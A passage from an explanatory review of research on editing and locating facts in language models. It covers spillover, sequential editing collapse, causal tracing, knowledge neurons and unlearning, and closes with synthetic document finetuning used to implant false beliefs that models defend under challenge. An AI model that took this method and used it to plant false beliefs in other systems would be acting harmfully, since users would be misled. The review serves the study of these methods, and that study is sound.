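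Many of the similar pairs are facts about different subjects. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9 per cent of its links joined facts about different subjects.

These correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would predict the effects of an ordinary edit. Baser and colleagues chose their pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. A second analysis in the paper, apparently of the same pairs, gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. High similarity also does not guarantee spillover. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a similarity of 0.88, but changing Denmark's capital to London barely affected the probability of "Stockholm". Even when an edit does shift the output for another fact,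 the answer may still be correct.

Part of the similarity may also come from the wording of the prompts. Many of them state the relation before the name, as in "The official language of Germany is", so the vector at the name can reflect the relation too. Two questions about official languages might then have similar vectors even if the model stores the answers separately.

### An edit that breaks a ring

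Spillover can also damage a structure that many facts depend on. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three rings, each containing all the entities in a different random order. The facts stated which entity was one to four steps away from another on a given ring, in either direction.

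The model recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts, depending on the ring. It did equally well on facts that were left out of training but followed from others, so it had learned more than a list. When the researchers plotted its internal vectors for the entities, the points formed rings. Such a model may not need a separate entry for each fact, because an entity's position on a ring determines all eight of its neighbours there.

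The researchers then edited single facts, for example by changing an entity's neighbour on one ring. The order of the other two rings is independent, so no fact about them should change. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on a ring that the edit did not concern and that the editing method had not used as a source of facts to protect. The distance is the number of steps between the old answer and the new one:

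| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

After a ROME edit that moved the answer by two steps instead of one, the model lost most of its accuracy on an unrelated ring. Even edits that corrected the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy on the unrelated ring by an average of 22 points with ROME and 2 to 7 points with the other methods. After the most damaging edits, the plotted points no longer formed a ring, which Nishi and colleagues call "representation shattering". Their measure of distortion, which compares the distances between all pairs of entities before and after an edit, accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy.

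The broken ring partly overlaps with the evidence from the wrong answers. The model computes its answers from these vectors, so if the answers go badly wrong, we would expect the vectors to look wrong too. The model was also extremely crowded, with 2,048 entities represented in vectors of only 24 numbers. Single edits to real language models do far less damage, as ROME's neighbour scores on GPT-2 XL showed.

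The researchers found milder versions of the effect in larger models. Llama 3 8B represents the months of the year in a ring. The researchers used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements into the model about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring was distorted and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. The edits required some distortion of the ring, but the reasoning test was not about months, so the decline there is spillover. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers edited the facts about which countries 25 cities are in. Reassigning a city to the country furthest away in the model's internal space caused only about 15 per cent more distortion than reassigning it to the nearest one.

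### Thousands of edits in a row

Interference too small to matter after one edit can add up over many. In the imaginary layer with ten times as many keys as dimensions, each edit would shift an unrelated value by about 0.8 per cent of the intended change. If the shifts were independent, after 2,000 edits they would typically add up to about 35 per cent of one intended change. Each edit can also disturb the facts inserted before it, so the earliest inserted facts are disturbed most.

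Hu and colleagues concluded that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. But the editing method also matters. AlphaEdit protects old facts only approximately, and Liu, Liu and Li (2026) found in *BetaEdit* that these small errors accumulate. When they used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the disturbance to old values kept growing and was often larger than with MEMIT.

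Several groups have tried to limit this growth. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) linked a model's general abilities to the directions that its weight matrices amplify most, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting those directions helped in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Ordinary training can cause a similar problem, because it raises the probability of the new answer without preserving the relative probabilities of the other words. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that these small shifts may also add up, and changes the training objective to prevent them.

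The clearest evidence about the cause comes from a November 2026 comparison of making edits one at a time with making them all at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B, while editing 10,000 facts together still worked. They then designed a way to add facts one at a time and get the same weights as if they had made all the edits together. After *t* edits, the weights are

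*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*⁻¹, where *A* = *C*₀ + *k*₁*k*₁ᵀ + … + *kₜkₜ*ᵀ and *B* = *r*₁*k*₁ᵀ + … + *rₜkₜ*ᵀ.

Here *W*₀ is the original matrix, *C*₀ is the same as in MEMIT, and each *r* is the difference between a key's new value and the original layer's output for that key. Each new fact adds one term to *A* and one to *B*.

The new method keeps the weights from growing without limit. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the total change can grow in proportion to the number of edits, *t*. If the editor adds past keys to *A* but leaves the earlier weight changes as they are, each new change has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, but the total can still grow like the logarithm of *t*. With the new method, *A* and *B* grow together, so the total stays below a fixed limit. These are worst-case limits, but the methods ranked in the same order in the experiments.

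The results for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact were as follows. The first three columns give the percentage of prompts for which the expected answer was the most probable output, a stricter test than whether it beat one alternative. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge:

| Edits | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
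| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

After 10,000 edits, the model kept most of the new facts and nearly all of its general knowledge. The same kind of model, with the same overlapping keys, collapsed under earlier editing methods, so superposition cannot be the whole reason for those collapses. Much of the damage came from letting errors build up. A model's collapse after thousands of edits is therefore poor evidence that its facts are inseparable.

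The neighbour scores are low even without editing. In *BetaEdit*, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored only 14 to 15 per cent before any edits. If the unedited Qwen3-8B scores about the same, it lost more than a third of its correct answers about neighbours over 10,000 edits. The method that edits all the facts together had exactly the same neighbour scores, so the order of the edits did not cause this loss. On a second dataset, ZsRE, the score for unrelated questions fell only from 38.2 to 37.2 per cent between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. The remaining spillover is therefore greatest among CounterFact's neighbours, where we expect keys to overlap most.

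## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to change it?

Locate-and-edit methods are based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. The original evidence for this was that, averaged over many facts, causal tracing effects peaked in the middle layers and ROME edits made in those layers generalized best. But these averages could agree even if the location of a particular fact has no bearing on where that fact is easiest to edit. Hase and colleagues therefore traced and edited the same facts and compared the results fact by fact.

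### One fact at a time

They sampled a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was something in the model to locate. ROME and MEMIT normally edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9 (3 to 8 counting from 0). Tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in the usual range nearly always worked.

The researchers then used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine layers, from layer 1 to layer 28, the last. For each edit, they recorded the rewrite score and the fact's tracing effect at the same layer. To measure the tracing effect, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and used the token with the largest effect. They expressed this effect as a share of the probability that the noise had removed.

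If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and ease of editing was −0.13, which is weak and in the wrong direction. At most other layers it was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.947), and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% (R² = 0.016). Together they explained 94.8% (R² = 0.948), so adding information about where the fact traces to explains only 0.1 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

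Most facts may be spread across every layer, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 74 facts with tracing effects concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with the ZsRE dataset, when restoring ten layers instead of five, and when locating facts by setting MLP outputs to zero and measuring how much the answer's probability fell.

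### Making the edit resemble the trace

Tracing restores a true answer after noise has hidden the subject, whereas a standard edit inserts a false answer and leaves the prompt intact. Hase and colleagues suspected that this difference might hide a real connection, so they designed four other editing tasks. The table describes them for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the most that tracing added to R², in percentage points, across four editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, and finetuning of one layer or of five):

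| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Make "Sweden" probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" improbable | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" probable even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

Fact Forcing is closest to tracing, because it uses the same noised input and has the same goal, and it showed the strongest connection. With finetuning, the tracing effect explained about 10 per cent of the variation by itself and added about 3 points to what the choice of layer explained. Fact Amplification also tries to make the true answer more probable but uses a clean prompt, and its connection was weaker, so the researchers conclude that the noise produces the connection. Zhang and Nanda suspect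 that noise puts a model into states that ordinary text never produces. If they are right, tracing may partly measure how a model recovers from damaged input, which is little help in changing its answers to normal questions.

We cannot tell from the Fact Erasure result whether a fact's location matters for really removing it. The task required only that "Spain" become improbable, and an edit can achieve this by working against the stored fact while leaving it in place. This limits what looks like the most damaging result, since we would expect location to matter most when someone wants to remove a fact.

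### Was there anything left to predict?

The R² of 0.947 needs careful reading because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last. If nearly all edits succeed, there is little variation for tracing or any other measure to predict.

The choice of layer predicts success so well mainly because edits to layer 28, the last layer, fail. The standard deviation of the rewrite scores is about 0.32, calculated from the prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report. It would have been 0.31 if every edit had scored 1 at the other eight layers tested and 0 at layer 28. By this measure, it makes little difference whether an editor picks layer 5 or layer 17.

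This weakens the claim that the choice of layer matters enormously, but the claim about tracing holds up better. Other methods and scores leave far more variation unexplained. The table gives R² as a percentage:

| Edit | Score | Layer only | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ROME | Rewrite | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Standard, finetuning one layer | Rewrite | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| Standard, MEMIT | Rewrite | 67.7 | 67.8 |
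| Tracing Reversal, ROME | Rewrite | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| Standard, ROME | Paraphrase | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Standard, ROME | Neighbourhood | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The paraphrase scores are the most useful test because the choice of layer leaves 72 per cent of their variation for tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect explained only another 2.4 percentage points of the variation. On its own, it explained 0.1 per cent, which suggests that its relationship with success differs from layer to layer. When the researchers averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the correlation with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers. A ceiling on the scores could hide a positive correlation, but it would not normally produce a negative one.

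The choice of layer also explains very little in some of these rows, and neither layer nor tracing predicts neighbourhood scores well. Hase and colleagues summarise their results by saying that layer is a far better predictor than tracing, so that summary applies to the rewrite score and less clearly to the side effects of an edit.

None of these scores measures whether the model's other answers change as the edit implies, and the depth of the edit does matter for that. In the two-hop experiments on GPT-J, edits to early layers almost always failed when the model needed the edited fact for the second step. Someone editing a model may therefore have good reason to care where it keeps its copies of a fact, even if editing nearly any layer can change the answer to a direct question.

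### Overriding a fact from another layer

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact while it processes a prompt, which is different from showing where a change to the weights will alter the answer, as editing experiments do. They still see value in tracing. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it edits there than at other tokens.

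To explain why edits succeed in layers where a fact does not seem to be stored, they propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to the running vector, so an edit in one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle", making 10 in total. An edit at layer 6 that adds 15 points to the score for "Rome" will change the answer, although the later layers still add the same 10 points for "Seattle". Tracing would correctly locate the original fact in layers 16 to 20, even though the edit works at layer 6.

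Real layers are less independent than this, because later layers respond to what earlier ones have added. An early edit might therefore also change what later layers retrieve. Hase and colleagues find their hypothesis surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model. They left the hypothesis for others to test.

Another explanation is that the model already has several working copies of a fact, as Hochman and colleagues found, and tracing may pick out only some of them. This would explain why a trace is incomplete, but not by itself why editing one place is enough, since the untouched copies should go on producing the old answer. The new value would also have to outweigh those copies or prevent the model from using them, so the two explanations fit together. After an edit, GPT-J went on giving old answers to two-hop questions, as we would expect if the edit changed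 the answer to the direct question but left another copy intact.

The best layer also depends on the goal of the edit. Hase and colleagues measured essence drift, the unwanted change in a subject's other properties. They had the unedited model write short descriptions of the subject, then checked how much less predictable these became after the edit. Edits to later layers generally caused less drift, which was mostly the opposite of the pattern for the other scores.

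A location found before an edit may also become outdated during it. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) finetuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and repeatedly measured which connections between components a task depended on. The important components changed during training, even for tasks a model had already mastered. A researcher who freezes everything outside the original location may freeze components the model would have come to use. But they also found that attention components changed much more than MLP components, which they associate with factual knowledge, so this problem is probably less serious when editing facts than when teaching skills.

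### Knowledge neurons

Tracing covers whole layers, or several at once, so its poor predictions might just reflect its coarseness. Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a fact can be located in two to five "knowledge neurons". To score a neuron, their method raises its activation gradually from zero to its actual value *w* and adds up the effect on the probability *P* of the correct answer:

attribution = *w* ∫₀¹ *P*′(γ*w*) dγ = *P*(*w*) − *P*(0).

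The score is how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were silenced and everything else stayed the same. If several neurons can each do the same job, they may all get low scores, because the others compensate when one is silenced.

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to grammar. They gave the language model BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "Raymond is selling [blank] sketches", and looked for neurons that favour "these" and "those" over "this" and "that". One neuron stood out for the two plural words and another for the two singular ones. The agreement between "these" and "sketches" is a matter of grammar rather than a fact about the world, but the method located it in just as few neurons as it does a fact.

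The small number of neurons is partly a product of the search. Niu and colleagues started with neurons that scored highly on at least 70 per cent of the prompts, then raised or lowered that threshold until two to five neurons remained. The search therefore cannot show that only a few neurons are involved.

They also found that suppressing or amplifying knowledge neurons shifts the probabilities of words but seldom changes which word the model prefers. A later comparison of editing methods supports this. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, report that GPT-J gave the new answer 18.1 per cent of the time after knowledge-neuron edits, compared with 21.5 per cent with no edit. The knowledge-neuron edits also did worse than no edit on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

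Niu and colleagues also criticize ROME, which failed two tests they added. The first was whether changing Canada's capital to another city also changes the model's answer about which country that city is the capital of. The second was whether an edit still holds when a word is replaced with a synonym, such as "toothache" with "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which make certain words more likely in certain contexts, rather than knowledge.

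The grammar result shows that the method does not pick out facts specifically. But a network could store both facts and grammatical patterns in its MLP neurons, so the result does not rule out stored facts. The reversal failures are also weak evidence that facts are absent, because models fail to reverse facts learned in ordinary training too. The study does undermine the argument that if changing certain neurons affects the answer, the model must store the fact in them.

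### Random places can work as well

In the general form of that argument, researchers find a candidate location, edit it, see the behaviour change as expected, and take this as confirmation. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how strong such confirmation is by comparing a location chosen by a standard method with locations chosen at random.

Wang and Veitch worked with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention layers), and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An earlier method had selected the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones and pushed those activations in the "true" direction, which made the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch applied the same push to random sets of 16 heads, it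 worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect (the difference had a *p*-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). At this stage, the evidence that the earlier method had found the right heads looked very strong.

But the comparison was unfair, because the push came from the same statistics used to select the heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edit at the selected heads worked about as well as finetuning across the whole model, but the edit at the random heads often worked just as well.

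Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so the researchers also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits matched the full finetuning, though the selection method had not identified any of those five heads as promising. If someone can control a behaviour equally well from several unrelated places, it is not located in any one of them.

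Wang and Veitch distinguish a weak and a strong sense of localization. In the weak sense, a behaviour is localized wherever an edit can change it, so a successful edit is by definition evidence of localization. In the strong sense, the location must be unique or at least necessary. There may be useful senses in between, but they see none that would count a location that is no better than a random one.

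We can learn only a limited amount about ROME from this experiment, because truthfulness is not a single fact. A push towards truthful answers has to work across hundreds of questions, but it can work by making the model more cautious in general or less likely to repeat popular errors. An edit to where the model places the Eiffel Tower has to change that answer without changing where it places the Louvre. Fewer locations in the model might allow such a specific change. Experiments on facts still need a control, though. To show that a location is special, researchers have to show that an edit there works better than the best edit at a random location.

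### Editing selected neurons

Pan and colleagues ran a control of this kind on facts. Their method, FiNE, scores each MLP neuron by how much it directly adds to the right answer at the end of the prompt, calculated as the neuron's activation multiplied by how strongly its output vector favours the answer word. FiNE selects about 20 neurons per fact and learns a vector to add to each one's output. It changes tens of thousands of weights, compared with tens of millions for ROME.

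They then replaced the selected neurons with random ones and trained the edit again in the same way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the edited question and to versions that use another name for the subject:

| Model | Edited question, selected | Edited question, random | Other names, selected | Other names, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 60.8 |
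| Llama 2 7B | 99.9 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 79.0 |

On the two Llama models, editing random neurons changed the answer itself almost as well as editing the selected ones. But on all three models, edits to the selected neurons carried over better to other names for the subject. ROME's performance fell much less when Pan and colleagues removed its localization step. Its success fell by two to three points and its score on other names by two to six, while its answers about the subject's other properties improved.

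So localization can help with editing if it is good enough, and the benefit appears in how an edit generalizes, which the rewrite score does not measure. But this only partly restores the link between where a fact is stored and where to change it. On questions that test logical consequences, GPT-J scored 17.5 per cent after FiNE edits, 16.1 after ROME edits and 14.8 with no edit.

It is also doubtful that FiNE locates facts. For the Indian citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde, the top neurons in GPT-J are associated with words such as "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "Gujarat". These neurons seem to relate to India in general, and presumably contribute to answers about many other people. FiNE scored well on leaving other facts unchanged, but nearly all of those tests concerned other properties of the same subject. In the main dataset, only 0.9 per cent concerned a different subject. The scores are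 therefore weak evidence of whether the model still gave the same citizenship for other Indian actors.

### Planting facts in known weights

In all these studies, nobody knows where the trained model stores a fact, so researchers can only compare one method of locating it with another. If the methods disagree, either could be wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing where the information would be stored before the model learned it.

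They continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and randomly assigned each group its own 5 per cent of the weights in a pool that covered most of the model. Training on text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. The models learned many of the details and did about as well as before on general tests.

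The researchers then tried to make the models forget the people in three of the groups and remember those in the other three. This task, called unlearning, tests location more clearly than editing does, because it doesn't require inserting a new answer. The researchers measured precision as the probability that a weight from the right groups changed more than a weight from elsewhere, using the most favourable of several measures of change. A score of 0.5 means the method did not distinguish between the two kinds of weight.

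In the main experiment, on email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less probable. A method restricted to the weights known to hold the addresses scored 0.915, but SimNPO hid the addresses almost as well. SimNPO therefore changed the model's answers with almost no preference for the weights that stored the information. AlphaEdit, which edits layers that earlier research had linked to facts, was no more precise and was the worst of the methods at making the model forget.

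The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the addresses. They briefly trained each model on other people's details, then asked for each forgotten address up to 200 times. They recovered the fewest from the model that had been edited with knowledge of the right weights. Many addresses came back after AlphaEdit and after MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose where to intervene, and some came back after SimNPO.

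This is the best evidence that location matters, and it concerns removal, which the Fact Erasure task did not really test. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the method that used the location. The two methods also had different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference.

The planted storage is also artificial, because ordinary training does not confine information about a group of people to a random 5 per cent of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues accept that a normal model's memories may not be very localized. Even in their models, about 200 people share each set of weights, so the experiment gives a known location for a group rather than for a single fact. But it shows that training can force a transformer to store separate bodies of information in different weights.

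A later study, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), suggests that accurately locating a fact may not be enough to decide what to change. In a controlled experiment, researchers could accurately identify where the information had been planted, but this did not predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights also depended on the training objective and the kind of personal detail. The paper does not conclude that localization is uninformative.

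One reason may be that where a model stores a fact matters less than what else depends on the same structure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used the same data and the same three unlearning methods on models that differed in how much their representations overlapped. Models with less overlap could forget more without losing what they were supposed to keep. In such cases, knowing exactly where a fact is stored would still not show whether an editor could remove it without damaging other knowledge.

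Another possibility is that researchers should look for the stage of processing where the model looks up a fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) points out that causal tracing finds the components that matter most for the output, which may include some that merely extract a fact the model has already looked up. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the fact is still in the running vector, and someone may find another way to get it out. The paper hypothesizes that edits will last better if they target the MLP layers that look up the fact.

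### Removing a capability

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, report that localization helps when the target is a whole capability. They wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks from three models with roughly four to eight billion parameters. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapped the model's activations between the two. They counted a component as important if the harmless activation made the model worse at the hazardous question, or if the reverse swap made it better at giving the hazardous answer.

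They then compared the components they had located with random sets of the same size. With small and medium-sized sets, intervening on the located components generally reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions much more than intervening on the random ones. The gap narrowed as the sets grew, as expected, because larger random sets include more of the important components by chance. Removing the localization stage from Das and Roy's full method worsened the balance between what the model forgot and what it kept more than removing any other stage did.

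Wang and Veitch's experiment suggests caution about this comparison. Their selected heads also beat random ones easily until Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each location. Das and Roy seem to have applied the same procedure to every set of components, so a random set might have done better with an edit designed for it.

Even if the advantage is real, it may not extend to individual facts. This study measures a capability by the score on a large set of multiple-choice questions, which cover many facts and some ability to use them. Components that contribute a little to most of these questions will stand out, and disabling them will lower the average even if the model can still answer many of the questions. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.8 to 37.8 per cent, while accuracy on the cybersecurity questions changed by about half a point at most. This is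 good evidence that the two domains are partly separate, but it does not show whether one fact about biology is separate from another.

The tasks also differ in what counts as success. Removing a capability means making answers worse across a domain, which a random change to a few components is unlikely to do. Rewriting a fact means getting the model to give one new answer, and the 2023 experiments showed that an edit in almost any layer can do this by overriding what the other layers contribute. Knowing a location can therefore help an editor choose what to change to break a capability, while giving little help in choosing where to write a new fact.

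The located components contained only part of the capability. The top 20 per cent of components accounted for about 58 per cent of the measured effect in Qwen3-8B and about half in the other two models. The rest was spread thinly across the network. After the removal, brief training on the hazardous subject restored much of the capability, although more slowly than after the methods Das and Roy used for comparison.

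## Can a fact be taught so that its consequences follow?

Most of the methods described so far change a small part of a model until it completes one sentence differently. In ordinary training, a model is trained on many texts that contain the same fact, some stating it and others assuming it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) imitated this process to see whether it implants false facts more thoroughly than editing does. They measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. A deeply implanted fact should affect the model's answers on related subjects, survive challenges, and resemble true statements in the model's activations.

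### Describing a world where the fact is true

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on thousands of generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. For the false claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the description also said that they use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Another language model then generated ideas for documents that might mention these practices, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised the documents.

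A full run used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 to generate. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. These steps made the model less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.

The description can also settle questions that a bare claim leaves open. For example, changing only the formula for gravity, so that it weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, doesn't settle whether a year on Earth would have a different length.

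Slocum and colleagues compared document training with two other methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each fact and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit. They implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, which is far larger than the models in most editing experiments. The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

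| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's training cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

The last group is the least informative about changing a belief, because the model had no old fact to overwrite. The group also includes a real event, the shooting of Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025.

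### Using the fact and defending it

The behavioural tests went well beyond asking for the fact itself. For the cake example, they looked roughly like this:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Causal implication | Describe safety rules about temperature in a commercial bakery |
| Rough estimate | Work out a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment |
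| Self-scrutiny | Answer a question about baking after a warning that its finetuning included something false |
| Critique | Find the errors in a text that recommends 450°F |
| Debate | Defend its answer over four turns against another model |

Claude 4 Sonnet classified each answer as fitting either the false claim or the true one. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so the scores cover only answers that fitted one of the two claims.

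AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a claim, but the model did not use the claim consistently in related tasks. Prompting and document training both did well on the first three tests, except on egregious claims. Training on documents about gravity affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. One of the false claims was that Kansas voters approved an amendment in August 2022 that removed abortion rights from the state constitution, when in fact 59 per cent voted against it. After the researchers warned each model that its finetuning had included something false, the prompted model answered that voters had rejected the amendment, while the model trained on documents still answered that it had passed. In a debate, the prompted model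 eventually acknowledged that its account was inconsistent, but the document-trained model kept arguing for the false result, citing details from the invented description.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted facts. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they already hold to be true.

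The document-trained models gave up the false claim much more often when a simulated web search returned a full description of the true facts. But a search result supporting the false claim also easily swayed unedited models, so changing an answer in response to such evidence does not show that an implanted fact is shallow.

### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Document training was much less reliable for blatantly false claims. A model trained on the false law of gravity used the inverse-cube formula when it solved physics problems. But when it had to find the errors in a text that stated the same formula, it identified the formula as false.

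Such a model seems to keep both laws and use one or the other depending on the question. The documents may have added a new law without removing the old one, much as GPT-J still gave old answers to some two-hop questions after an edit. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues more generally that language models have collections of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher can easily check. On that view, it may be a mistake to ask which law the model really believes.

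Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 facts, this probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most tests. The apparent reliability of the documents mattered much less. When the researchers began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, this weakened the effect of training only for the egregious claims, although the model could easily recognize the notice when asked. A person who read 40,000 articles with such a warning would probably not believe them. So this kind of training can produce something that resembles a belief without the model weighing the evidence as a person would.

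Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of belief using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually labelled the implanted claim true and the correct one false, except for the most egregious claims.

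But the prompted models passed this test and then abandoned the claims when challenged. A probe reads activations, so it may pick up what the model is treating as true at that moment. Passing the test is weaker evidence of a lasting belief in the weights.

In a stricter test, researchers looked for any single direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe caught most of the false facts, but missed all those set after the cutoff and three of the five set before it. This does not prove that the model disbelieves the facts the probe caught, because the probe relied partly on features related to how normal or surprising something is, and the synthetic documents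 used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do.

### Drawing conclusions or repeating them

If a model is taught only that cakes bake at 450°F and then plans a kitchen for hotter ovens, it has drawn a conclusion. But the training documents describe a whole world in which the claim is true, including its background and possible implications, so the model may have learned many connected claims directly and had little left to infer. Similarly, if Henry is told that his keys are in the refrigerator, that they are not in his jacket, and that there is no point in searching the bedroom, he doesn't have to infer the last two from the first.

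The scoring makes this harder to resolve. The judge could count a rough estimate as evidence of belief only if the answer included specific details of the false claim, such as the temperature of 450°F. If a model raised its estimate of repair costs because hotter ovens wear out sooner, without mentioning any such details, the judge was supposed to mark the answer ambiguous. A model that merely repeated the details would therefore score better than one that adjusted its estimate correctly without mentioning them.

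One set of sample answers shows the problem. The false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence, and the task was to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect, but the claim did not visibly affect its estimate of $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit did not mention the effect and estimated $23.4 million. The document-trained model cited invented research from the description and estimated $66 million, including $12.7 million from research partnerships. That higher figure may reflect the false claim or may just be a different guess.

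The long answers may also help. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two finetuned facts when they wrote out the steps but not when they had to answer immediately. Document training may work partly because it makes a model bring up the implanted fact without a reminder. Once the model has written that cakes bake at 450°F, the claim is in its context, and the model can reason from it as if a user had supplied it.

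Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by changing how many different instructions they used to generate the documents, while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on the tests of wider consequences. So repeating the description, including its supporting details, was not enough. The varied documents may have taught the model to use the claim in more situations, or they may simply have stated more of its consequences.

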